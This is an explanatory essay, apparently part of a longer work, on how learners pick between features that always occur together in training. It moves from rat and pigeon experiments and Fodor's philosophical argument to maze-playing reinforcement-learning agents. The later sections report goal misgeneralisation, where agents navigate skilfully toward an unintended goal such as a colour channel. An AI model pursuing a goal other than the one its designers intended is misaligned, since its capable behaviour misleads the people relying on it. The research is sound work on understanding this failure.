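The shared error need not change, so earlier training with a tone should still block learning about a light, however salient the light is for food. Schindler and Weiss tested this in 1985. Rats first learned to press for food during a tone, or to avoid shock during a light, pairings they normally learn less readily. The researchers then added the other feature for 15 sessions. In the test, the food-trained rats relied mainly on the tone and the shock-trained rats on the light, the reverse of what happens without the earlier training. Weiss and Panlilio found the same in pigeons.

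But LoLordo, Jacobs and Foree had found no blocking in a similar pigeon experiment in 1982. Weiss and Panlilio suggest that the lamp over the grain, which lit when food arrived, weakened the training with the tone. That could explain the food result but not the shock result, for which they point to other distractions, such as the chamber briefly going dark whenever a bird pressed the treadle between trials. These explanations are plausible, but they come from comparing two experiments that differed in several ways.

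### Newborn rats

Adult rats could have learned these biases before they entered an experiment. Whenever a rat eats, it tastes something and then feels the effects in its gut, while lights and sounds are more likely to go with events outside its body. Testa argued in 1974 that such experience might explain Garcia and Koelling's result.

Domjan and his colleagues tested this with five-day-old rats. At that age a rat's eyes and ears are still closed, so the researchers used the feel of smooth cardboard instead of a light and click. They put saccharin into the pups' mouths or placed the pups on the cardboard, and gave them either a shock or lithium, which made them ill. They then measured how much saccharin the pups swallowed, and how long they stayed on the cardboard when they could move to terrycloth. Illness produced an aversion to the taste but not to the cardboard, and shock did the opposite.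 One-day-old pups gave similar results.

The one-day-old pups learned about the taste when the injection followed immediately, but not when the researchers waited 30 minutes. Their bias towards connecting taste with illness therefore can't depend on the adult ability to learn over long delays.

Day-old pups have had very little time to learn which sensations go with illness. They could have learned this before birth, but Domjan considers a strong genetic basis more plausible. The results support an inborn distinction between taste and touch, but they do not show that newborn rats would connect lights and clicks with shock if they could see and hear.

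The origin of the bias between sounds and lights is less certain. Jacobs and LoLordo suggested that it may help rats escape predators, since a rat that hears a predator tends to run towards a dark hole. Weiss and Panlilio consider such evolutionary explanations speculative. They reversed the bias with earlier training, which could mean that the bias is learned, or that it is inborn but experience can override it.

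## Fodor's argument that reinforcement cannot settle what is learned

What an animal learns depends partly on the animal. The newborn rats, for example, connected illness with a taste but not with the feel of cardboard. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning always depends on the learner in this way, because when two features always occur together, reinforcement alone cannot determine which one the animal learns about. His main target was Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, but he thought the same objection had already defeated B. F. Skinner's theory of learning.

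In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) describe Skinner's theory as having two parts: an animal first produces responses more or less at random, and reinforcement then strengthens some links between stimulus and response while others weaken. In this theory, nothing inside the animal affects which links grow stronger, apart from reflexes and earlier learning.

### The argument in steps

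Fodor wrote mostly about evolution and brought in learning as a parallel. Fodor (2008), in *Against Darwinism*, and the later book together supply this argument about learning:

1. In Skinner's theory, only actual reinforcements of an animal's actual behaviour can change what it learns. Events that could have happened but did not have no effect.
2. If two features are coextensive in training, every reinforced response to an object with one feature is also a reinforced response to an object with the other.
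3. Reinforcement therefore cannot favour one feature over the other.
4. Animals nevertheless often learn about one more than the other.
5. Something in the learner must therefore decide between them.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat the argument from identical reward records, and split tests support step 4. Step 1 matters because a bird that has learned to choose green and one that has learned to choose triangles would behave differently only with objects that have just one of these features, such as a red triangle. Training includes no such objects, so this difference never affects how much food the bird gets.

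Step 5 needs qualifying because chance may also play a part. One pigeon may happen to look first at the middle of the key, where the triangle is, and another at the coloured edge. But a first glance can affect later pecking only through how the bird sees and learns, so a full explanation still has to include those processes.

### Selecting and selecting for

Fodor puts his argument in terms of the difference between selecting something and selecting it for a feature. Someone who selects elephants also selects animals that live in Africa, if elephants live there. But that person may have selected the elephants for their big ears, without caring where the animals live. Philosophers call "selects" extensional because a true sentence containing it stays true when we swap one description for another that fits exactly the same things. They call "selects for" intensional because the same swap can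 make a true sentence false.

*Darwin was wrong?* (2009), a philosophy blog post, applies this distinction to the word "learn". In its example, a rat gets food for pressing a bar when it sees a bright red triangle. If "learn" is extensional, the rat has learned to press for red things, triangles, closed figures, and things with any other feature the rewarded objects shared. If the rat then doesn't press for a dull blue circle, which is also a closed figure, the theory is false.

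If "learn" is intensional, the rat may have learned about only one of these features, but Skinner's theory does not predict which. If the rat presses for anything red, a follower of Skinner can point out that it got food for pressing when it saw red, and can say the same about triangles if it presses for any triangle. The post concludes that the theory is false on one reading and trivially true on the other. It traces the argument, as Fodor presented it, to the linguist Noam Chomsky's review of Skinner's book on language.

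Fodor draws a parallel with evolution, using the example of frogs that snap at flies. If nearly all the small black dots around a frog are flies, a frog that snaps at black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor sees only two ways there could be selection for one habit over the other. An agent could select with a purpose, like a gardener who breeds zinnias for their market price even though the plants that sell best also have the most elaborate roots. Or a law of nature could determine which traits win. Fodor objects that nature has no purposes, and he doubts that there are such laws because whether a trait helps depends so much on the creature and its surroundings.

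Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini nevertheless judge the two theories differently, calling Skinner's false and Darwin's empty. Skinner proposed laws of association to explain how reinforcement strengthens some habits and not others. They think these laws are wrong, but they find no comparable account in Darwin.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with the blog post, in which Skinner's theory is empty on one reading. It also allows for a better associative theory. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reject associative theories in general, but the five steps count only against a theory in which the learner makes no difference to what is learned.

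### Finding out what was learned, and explaining it

Harnad replies that further experiments can show which feature an animal is using. In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, he proposes a split test for pigeons trained on a green triangle. He thinks correlated features are no problem for followers of Skinner, though they face many others.

But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini never denied that such experiments work. In the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, they answer critics who thought they had, agreeing that scientists separate linked causes all the time but arguing that natural selection cannot.

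A food dispenser can't do it either. The split test comes after training, so it can show that a bird learned about colour but not why. The reply therefore does not refute step 5.

Harnad accepts much of this. He writes that even behaviour an animal can learn by trial and error remains unexplained until someone describes the internal design that lets the animal learn. He takes this as a reason to build working models of learners, including neural networks.

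Harnad also distinguishes the green triangle from Chomsky's best-known example, the learning of grammar. Chomsky argued that children hear almost no sentences that break the deepest rules of grammar, and rarely break these rules themselves, so nobody corrects them. They therefore never get the evidence they need to work out the rules. Harnad accepts this "poverty of the stimulus" argument for grammar but sees no sign that it applies to learning in general. A trainer can give a pigeon the missing evidence by adding red triangles and green squares. This is a good answer to the claim that a pigeon could never learn a shape through reinforcement, but it does not explain what the pigeon learns before the trainer adds those objects.

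### Which feature does the causal work

In *It Got Eaten*, a review of the 2010 book, Godfrey-Smith replies to Fodor with an example about camouflage. In an imagined species, the colour of an animal's skin always goes with a certain colour in some hidden internal part. Predators spot and eat the animals whose skin stands out, so over the generations both the better skin colour and the internal colour that goes with it become common. Only the skin colour helped the animals survive, and a biologist can establish this by working out how individual animals died. According to Godfrey-Smith, this difference is enough for selection for one trait and not the other, with no need for an agent or a special law.

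Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that this makes the theory true by definition. If "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success", they argue, then selection cannot explain that success, just as John's being a bachelor cannot explain his being an unmarried man. But Godfrey-Smith wants to explain why a skin colour is common now, and the colour's effect on the survival of earlier animals can explain that without circularity.

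His approach also helps with the pigeon, but we have to ask separately what caused the food and what caused the peck. The food came because the bird pecked the key while the machine was set to deliver it. Even if the machine used a colour sensor, so that the green colour caused the food, a bird that went by shape would have got just as much food. So the cause of the food can't determine which feature the bird learns about.

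The cause of the peck can settle whether the bird learned about colour or shape. If green has a strong effect on the bird's eye and brain and the shape has a weak one, the food arrives just after brain activity that depended mostly on green. The food may then strengthen the effect of that activity on pecking. Someone who traced this process could explain why the bird learned about colour, and the explanation would be about the bird, as step 5 requires.

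The parallel with evolution also fails here. In Godfrey-Smith's example, the two linked colours become common together, whichever of them helps. But a pigeon can end up with a strong tendency to peck at green and almost none to peck at triangles, even though both features came with food equally often. A theory of learning has to explain this difference, which has no counterpart in the evolution of linked traits.

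### Three kinds of coextension

How much a split test can settle depends on why the two features go together.

Green and triangular occur together only in the training box, so testing each feature separately can show which one controls a bird's pecking. Further training can change the result.

Other features always occur together in an animal's environment. If every small black dot in a pond is a fly, a frog there will get the same result from snapping at dots as from snapping at flies. An experimenter can still separate the two by introducing something from outside the pond, such as the airgun pellets in Fodor's example. If the frogs snap at moving pellets, their snapping does not require a fly.

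The result is harder to interpret than the pigeon's. If the frogs refuse the pellets, it may be because the pellets break a lifelong pattern and seem strange. If they snap, we can say either that they are after small black things, or that they are after flies and have made a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because "flies or pellets" fits the frog's behaviour as well as "flies" does. A split test can identify the visible features that trigger a snap, but it can't settle whether a snap at a pellet is a mistake.

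Some pairs of features cannot be separated. For example, a closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides. An experimenter therefore cannot run a split test on these two features, and a trainer cannot reward one without the other.

An experimenter could still investigate how a pigeon recognises triangles. One test picture might show three lines whose ends do not meet, and another might show three corners with the middle of each side missing. A bird that pecks at the second picture but not the first probably uses corners to recognise the whole figure. This is an ordinary split test, because visible corners and visible lines can be shown separately. It could reveal a difference between two birds that treat every complete figure alike.

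"Has three sides" and "has one side fewer than a square" pick out the same figures, and a pigeon might recognise them by the same process under either description. If so, we could not tell from its behaviour which description was right. Fodor would say that the two thoughts can still differ, since a person can believe that a figure has three sides without having considered how many sides a square has.

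Fodor holds that minds contain thoughts about one of two coextensive things and not the other, and that natural selection could not have produced such thoughts, so he rejects the theory of natural selection. In *Debating Darwin*, Rosenberg agrees that this view of the mind conflicts with natural selection, but he keeps Darwin's theory and rejects the view. Applied to the pigeon, his position would mean that once we know how the bird recognises triangles and what it does about them, there is no further fact about which description it has in mind. This is easy to accept for pigeons but harder for people, who can say which description they were thinking of. Either way, we can still tell whether a bird has learned green or triangular, because birds that have learned different rules will treat a red triangle differently.

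### Rules that never run out

A single split test compares a small number of rules, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that there are always others. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain time *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue. If *t* is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after *t*.

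The same argument applies to the pigeon. If each display on the key counts as a new object, and *t* is midnight after the last training session, then every green triangle in training was also a grue triangle. A bird that had learned to peck at grue things would switch to blue ones the next morning. An experimenter can test this by showing the bird a green triangle and a blue one that day. If the bird pecks the green one, it was not following that rule, but it could still be following one that switches a week or a year later.

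We can also count the rules without bringing in time. With *k* features that each have two values, there are 2ᵏ possible objects. If a rule assigns "peck" or "leave" to each object, there are 2^(2ᵏ) possible rules. Once we know what the bird does with *n* of the objects, the number of rules that still fit is

2^(2ᵏ − *n*).

With colour and shape alone, *k* is 2, and training on two objects leaves 2² = 4 rules, which are the four patterns in the first section. With four features there are 16 objects, and the same training leaves 16,384 rules. Each further object we test halves that number, so we would have to test the other 14 to get down to one rule. With ten features, the number of rules left after training has 308 digits. An object always has more features than the experimenter has listed, such as its distance from the door or the hour at which it appears.

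*Darwin was wrong?* makes a similar point about the rat, for which every split test leaves endless candidates. But having many candidates does not mean that the experimenter should be in much doubt. To follow the grue rule, a pigeon would need to keep track of the date and reverse its preference at midnight, and nobody has a reason to think that pigeons can do this.

Goodman anticipated the complaint that "grue" is an artificial word with a date built into it. Let "bleen" apply to things that are examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen could define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen". To that person, "green" would be the word with a date in it. Definitions alone therefore cannot show that green is the more natural feature. Goodman proposed that we prefer words that people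 have often used successfully in past predictions, but this solution cannot be applied to a pigeon, because it has no words.

### Standards of similarity

Another American philosopher, W. V. Quine, gave an answer in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds* that does apply to pigeons. He held that an animal must treat some things as more alike than others before it can learn anything. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Some of these standards must be inborn, because an animal without any could not apply what it learned from one object to the next.

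The four coloured shapes can form 16 different groups, including the empty group and the group of all four. The green triangle belongs to eight of them. A learner could treat membership of each group as a feature, with all the features equally salient. If it gets food for pecking the green triangle, and follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a limit of 1, each of the triangle's eight features ends with a strength of 1/8.

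The green square, the red triangle and the red square each belong to four of those eight groups, so each has a total strength of 0.5. The learner would therefore respond equally to all three, although the red square has neither the colour nor the shape of the rewarded object. To generalise from a green triangle more to a green square than to a red square, the learner has to give some groups, such as the green things, more weight than others, and reinforcement did not supply those weights.

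Quine called this a commonplace of behavioural psychology and did not regard it as an objection to the study of learning by reinforcement. He also suggested that our standards of similarity suit the world reasonably well because creatures with badly misleading standards tend to die before they can reproduce.

Fodor could reply that this only moves the problem from learning to natural selection. If *t* lies in the future, ancestors that responded to grue would have survived exactly as well as those that responded to green, so natural selection could not have favored either. But natural selection works only on variants that arise. A mutation can easily change which wavelengths a pigment in the eye absorbs, but one that made a bird prefer green until a fixed date and blue afterwards would be extraordinary. Here, too, the way the organism is built rules out possibilities that differences in survival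 would not.

### Whether saliences already meet the argument

The Rescorla–Wagner rule is a theory of association, but what is learned under it depends on the learner as well as on reinforcement. Fodor's first three steps apply to the rule, because the food determines only the sum of the strengths of green and triangular. The rule already includes step 5, because how that sum divides depends on how salient each feature is to the learner and on their starting strengths.

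Salience can help explain why a bird learned about colour if we measure it in a different experiment. Without that measurement, a follower of Fodor might suspect that the word is empty. If calling colour salient only means that the bird learned about colour, salience cannot explain why it did, just as being a bachelor cannot explain being unmarried. To measure salience separately, we could train some birds on green alone and others on a triangular shape alone. If each rewarded trial closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap for green and 10 per cent for triangular, the rule predicts strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 for new birds trained on the compound, without further adjustment. If the split test indicated 0.3 and 0.7 instead, either the rule would be wrong or salience would change when features appear together.

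The rule has failed some tests of this kind. It predicts the wrong order for two sorts of redundant feature in John Pearce's experiments, described in an earlier section. This failure is evidence against the rule, but also against the charge that it is empty, because a theory that fits every possible result cannot fail. The rule's successes, such as its explanation of blocking, matter too.

We may need a separate measurement of salience for every pairing of feature and outcome, as the experiments on taste and illness showed. The psychologist who applies the rule also has to supply its list of features. Someone who lists "green" and "triangular" has already left out "grue" and most of the 16 groups, and the rule does not explain why the pigeon's brain should leave them out too. To explain that, we have to study how pigeons see. Associative theories can therefore answer Fodor's question about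 colour and shape once somebody has measured the saliences, but they cannot explain why an animal can learn about some features and not others.

### Whether the bias must be a mental representation

Fodor wanted a stronger conclusion than step 5. He thought that how the mind represents things determines which of two coextensive features is learned. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini illustrate this with a person who considers cheating on their income tax, imagines going to jail, and decides against it. The thought of jail was enough to deter this person, who never cheated and so was never punished for it. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conclude that Skinner was wrong to leave such thoughts out of his theory.

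The example shows that a represented event can influence behaviour, but not that only a representation can decide between two coextensive features. An example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, which Fodor himself discusses, suggests that a representation isn't needed. Someone tips pebbles into a sieve with round holes. All the round pebbles are red, and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red pebbles fall through, but the sieve sorts by shape. A round green pebble would have fallen through as well.

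Fodor agrees, and explains that the sieve's structure determines what would have happened to the green pebble. He does not think this saves Darwin's theory, because natural selection involves competition and the sieve would work in the same way with a single pebble. But that difference is irrelevant to learning. The sieve's structure determines the outcome even though the sieve represents neither shape nor colour and only actual pebbles ever touch it. A pigeon also has a structure, which can determine how it would respond to a red triangle it has never seen.

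Some biases in animals look very much like this. An animal with only one kind of light-sensitive cell in its eyes cannot tell a difference in colour from a difference in brightness. If we train it on a green triangle and a red square of matched brightness, it will have to use the shape because it lacks a second pigment. The Durham pigeons may have used colour simply because they could see it on each seed they pecked. Neither explanation requires the animal to think about colour or shape.

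Fodor also argued that if learning means forming and testing hypotheses, a learner cannot acquire the concept of green by learning, because it must already be able to think about green things to test the hypothesis that green things bring food. This account of learning may describe a person who works through a puzzle by asking "Is it the colour?" But under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a bird only adjusts the strengths of its responses after each trial. Its visual system must already respond differently to green and red, which is a weaker requirement than having a concept of green.

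One test for a representation is whether a bias changes without new reinforcement. A person who has been choosing green things can switch to triangles as soon as someone tells them that colour no longer matters. Reynolds's pigeons also switched between colour and form when a lamp changed, but they had first earned food under both settings of the lamp. Reinforcement could therefore explain their switching, given that they could already see colours and forms.

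## Maze agents trained to reach a yellow line

Reynolds's two pigeons came to rely on different features, and he could not retrain either bird from the same starting point to find out why. Researchers can do this with artificial neural networks by training many copies of a network, changing one thing between copies, and giving them all the same test.

In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent. The network receives a picture as a set of pixel values, calculates which move to make, and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Its choices depend on a large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. A training program changes the weights so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. As with the pigeon, if two goals always lead to the same moves, the agent earns the same reward whichever one it pursues.

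### Capable behaviour with the wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may move skilfully towards the wrong thing, rather than getting stuck or moving at random. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation and defines it as a failure in which the agent still acts capably outside its training but gets little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a goal other than the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from the paper's experiments, in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

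Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all by comparing two explanations of its path, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following a fixed routine. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the path is more probable under the first explanation. On a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal when its path led to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it got stuck after the starting point had moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually judge by watching what the agent does.

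Goal misgeneralisation differs from a badly chosen reward. The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, which was reaching the coin, but in every training level going to the usual place earned at least as much.

### A yellow gem and a red line

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues closely resembles the pigeon's problem. They used a maze game that generates a new layout for each round, and rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. In training, the yellow object and the line were always the same object. They then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. When it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, the agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (*n* = 102).

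The agent seemed to have learned about colour rather than shape. This is goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines. A designer who wanted yellow things could have given the same rewards and been satisfied with the result.

An agent might prefer colour because colour is present in the pixel values, while shape has to be worked out from many pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed a problem with the original maze. The game draws each picture at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20 per cent of the time. When the red line disappeared, the agent could hardly have chosen it. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the yellow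 line.

### One hundred agents and one difference

To remove these problems, the researchers redrew the objects in pure colours and used only five-by-five mazes. They also removed dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training now took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, and they eventually trained more than 1,000 agents.

The first agent behaved like the original one. According to a blog post about the work, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, it reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81 per cent of tests. The researchers treated 80 per cent as a full preference. When they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time because the object was in the way.

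Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents in the same way, each for 10 million steps, changing only the random seed. The seed, a number from which a computer generates its random choices, determined each agent's initial weights and training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average and an agent moving at random took 96, so they could tell from the step count whether an agent had kept its skill.

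They ran the test three times with the same 100 agents, changing the colour of the line each time.

| Line offered with the yellow gem | Result |
|---|---|
| Red | Most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green | Many agents preferred the line, while others preferred the gem |
| Blue | All the agents preferred the gem, and some lost much of their skill |

When tested with a red line, the agents seemed to have learned about colour, but when tested with a green line, many of the same agents seemed to have learned about shape. Neither rule explains both results, because an agent that goes by yellow should ignore both lines and one that goes by shape should choose both.

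The agents' preferences also differed. The blog post singles out Agent-3016, which preferred the green line, and Agent-3472, which preferred the yellow gem. Both navigated the maze easily, and their training differed only in the random seed.

### How yellow looks to the network

The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colour. A colour picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Each number gives one pixel's brightness in that channel, from 0 to 255. Yellow combines red and green.

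| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a black background, a yellow line appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can find it using either one alone. An agent that uses only the green channel can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. It can't distinguish a green line from the yellow line in training, so it prefers the green line to the gem. An agent that uses only the red channel does the reverse.

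The mazes in the first test had nine background textures. Their brightness was unevenly spread over the three channels, so the line may have been easier to find in one channel than in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike.

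They also offered these agents a red line and a green line together. Both have the trained shape and neither is yellow, so an agent that had learned only about "yellow" and "line" should have had no preference. Instead, some agents preferred red and about as many preferred green. Many others had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

Someone testing this agent would probably list colour and shape as the possible features, as the experimenters did with the pigeon. That list leaves out brightness in the green channel, because people do not see yellow as separate amounts of red and green. A split test can only separate features the experimenter has thought of, and its result may be misleading if the learner uses another one. If the researchers had tested only the red line, they would have concluded that most agents preferred colour to shape.

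### Colour channels and shape together

The yellow gem and the green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that prefers the line there must also have learned something about the line's shape.

The additive rule used earlier for pigeons shows how the two could combine. Suppose an agent on a black background gives a weight *r* to brightness in the red channel, *g* to brightness in the green channel and *s* to the shape of a line, and goes to the object with the higher total. The objects then have these totals:

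- yellow line: *r* + *g* + *s*
- yellow gem: *r* + *g*
- red line: *r* + *s*
- green line: *g* + *s*

If training fixes only the total for the yellow line, say at 1, the three weights can be any numbers that add up to that total. The table shows three invented agents.

| Agent | *r* | *g* | *s* | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
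| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Agent A prefers the gem to the red line, but prefers the green line to the gem. It would seem to follow colour in the first test and shape in the second, although its weights never change. Agent B has the opposite preferences. Agent C gives more weight to shape and prefers either line to the gem. A real network is more complicated, since it may recognise a line only in the channels it uses, but this sketch is enough to make sense of several results.

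Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked their explanation with a linear regression, using each agent's preference between the green and red lines to predict its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. If the choice of channel explains both preferences, agents that prefer the green line should also prefer the gem. They generally did, and differences in the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (*R*² = 0.56).

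Chance in the tests is unlikely to explain the other 44 per cent, because with 1,000 mazes the standard error of each agent's percentage is at most 1.6 points. Some of it may arise because a straight line fits badly when most scores lie between about 20 and 80 per cent. The agents may also have differed in how much they used shape. In the sketch, the choice between the two lines depends on *g* and *r*, while the choice between the gem and the red line depends on *g* and *s*. If *s* were the same for every agent, the difference between *g* and *r* would determine both choices.

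Agent-8894 fits this suggestion well. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as the invented Agent C did. The researchers think it may have learned about shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

### A result that the channels do not explain

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one channel, so they expected all the agents to use that channel. They then gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the yellow line looks identical to the trained one, so an agent that had learned about both the channel and the shape should have chosen it. But the agents split roughly evenly between the two objects, and the researchers could not explain why.

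In another test, these agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, and some chose the red line more than 80 per cent of the time. A competent agent normally steps on an unwanted object in about 20 per cent of mazes, so those agents may have been steering around the other line. The researchers suggest that they may have treated green and blue lines as walls. If so, the green part of a yellow line might also have deterred some agents, but nobody has tested this.

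### Rare behaviour among 512 agents

A white line is bright in all three channels, so agents can find it in more ways. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed, and gave them 11 tests of 1,000 mazes each. They then searched the results for unusual agents.

Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. The two lines differ only in the blue channel, so these agents had apparently learned to ignore that channel. Agent-2505 had no colour preference in any test and remained highly capable throughout. Agent-2875 preferred purple lines, but when both lines were bright in only one channel it did worse than an agent moving at random. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

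Some oddities will appear by chance in so many results. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its percentages were so close to even that the researchers thought the pattern was almost certainly due to chance. A strong preference over 1,000 mazes is much harder to attribute to chance. But a single agent in 512 gives only a rough idea of how common such behaviour is, and someone who had trained ten agents would probably have missed it.

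The differences between agents come from the seed, but the seed changed both the initial weights and the order and choice of mazes, so the researchers don't know which mattered more. Varying the two separately could show this. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), which trained networks to classify strings of parentheses, used a separate seed for the order of the training examples.

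Seed dependence also occurs outside mazes. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, notes that models with similar accuracy on familiar kinds of data can differ substantially on unfamiliar kinds, and that runs with different seeds often differ in this way. Researchers call this underspecification because the training task does not specify which of several solutions the network should learn.

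The channel explanation may apply less widely. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concede that their simple maze may not have been varied enough for the agents to learn anything general, and expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually outweighed colour when no colour filled more than one channel, though they used only one type of network and one seed per agent.

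Giving an agent better inputs also removes some unwanted features, but not all of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), some agents received a symbolic description of the objects in a video game instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour had very little effect on these agents, but they still failed at most changes to how the game worked. The paper also cites an earlier finding that agents that seem to follow the ball in the table-tennis game Pong may instead be using the opponent's movements.

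### Adding mazes that separate the goals

A designer could add training mazes that separate colour from shape, but a few of them may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this for training meant to maximise average reward, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the total reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and only a fraction *α* of the training mazes separate the intended goal from another one. An agent that pursues the other goal loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is at most *α* below the best possible. If training can produce any agent within *ε* of the best, it can produce this one whenever *α* ≤ *ε*.

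The proof shows only that such an agent is possible. In practice, a few mixed examples can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, their agents became much more likely to go to the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead searched for levels in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward, and trained it on those. This reduced goal misgeneralisation compared with training on randomly chosen levels, but did not always prevent it.

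These methods still depend on which mazes are available. Suppose a designer wants the agent to reach yellow things, and adds rewarded yellow gems and unrewarded red lines to the original training. This separates colour from shape, as the red triangle and green square did for the pigeon. In the additive sketch, fitting this training requires *r* + *g* = 1 for the gem, *r* + *s* = 0 for the red line and *r* + *g* + *s* = 1 for the yellow line. The only solution is *g* = 1 and *r* = *s* = 0. Such an agent would make no mistakes in training, but would have learned to go to anything bright in the green channel, including a green line.

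## Maze agents trained on two goals in sequence

Every agent in the yellow-line experiments started from random weights and learned a single goal. Kamin's rats learned little about a light because they already knew about a noise, so an agent's earlier goals might also affect what it learns from a new one. Brown and Young tested this by training agents to reach one object and then training them further on another.

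The maze was an eight-by-eight grid with a new layout each round. The goal was a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, giving 12 possible goals. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other move. The goal's colour and shape stayed the same throughout each stage of training, so an agent could find it by either one.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They left blue goals out of the second stage because red and blue each fill one colour channel and should give equivalent results. For a later part of the work, they trained 190 more agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, a second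 object that had no effect on the reward.

In the test, each maze contained two objects. The objects came in the trained colours and shapes, plus one new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. The four colours and six shapes made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

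### Whether the agents had consistent preferences

Nothing in the training required an agent to rank these objects consistently. It could have preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that the agent reaches object A before object B is then

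1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where *D* is A's score minus B's. A lead of 100 points means that the agent picks A 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 400 points raises this to 91 per cent.

If an agent's choices are consistent in this sense, 24 scores can replace 276 separate probabilities. The researchers worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would prefer in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct 89.73 per cent of the time, excluding pairs in which an agent had chosen the two objects almost equally often.

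We can't tell from a consistent ranking which features produced it, because an agent that went by brightness in one colour channel would be consistent too. Brown and Young therefore averaged the scores of all the objects that shared a feature. An agent's score for red, for example, is its average score for red objects of all six shapes.

### Strong crosses and weak diamonds

After one stage of training, shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. A researcher who had used only red diamonds might have concluded that such agents choose by colour.

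Each of these agents was trained with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone could reverse an agent's preference. The contrast between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent could therefore be partly luck. The averages over many agents, in which the cross ranks first and black last, are more reliable because each feature appears in several goals.

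The maze walls were also black. An agent that headed for anything black would have kept bumping into them, losing 0.1 with each move. The walls broke the correlation between black and reward, much as unrewarded green squares would for a pigeon trained on green triangles, and agents with black goals learned to go by shape.

### Old goals that persist

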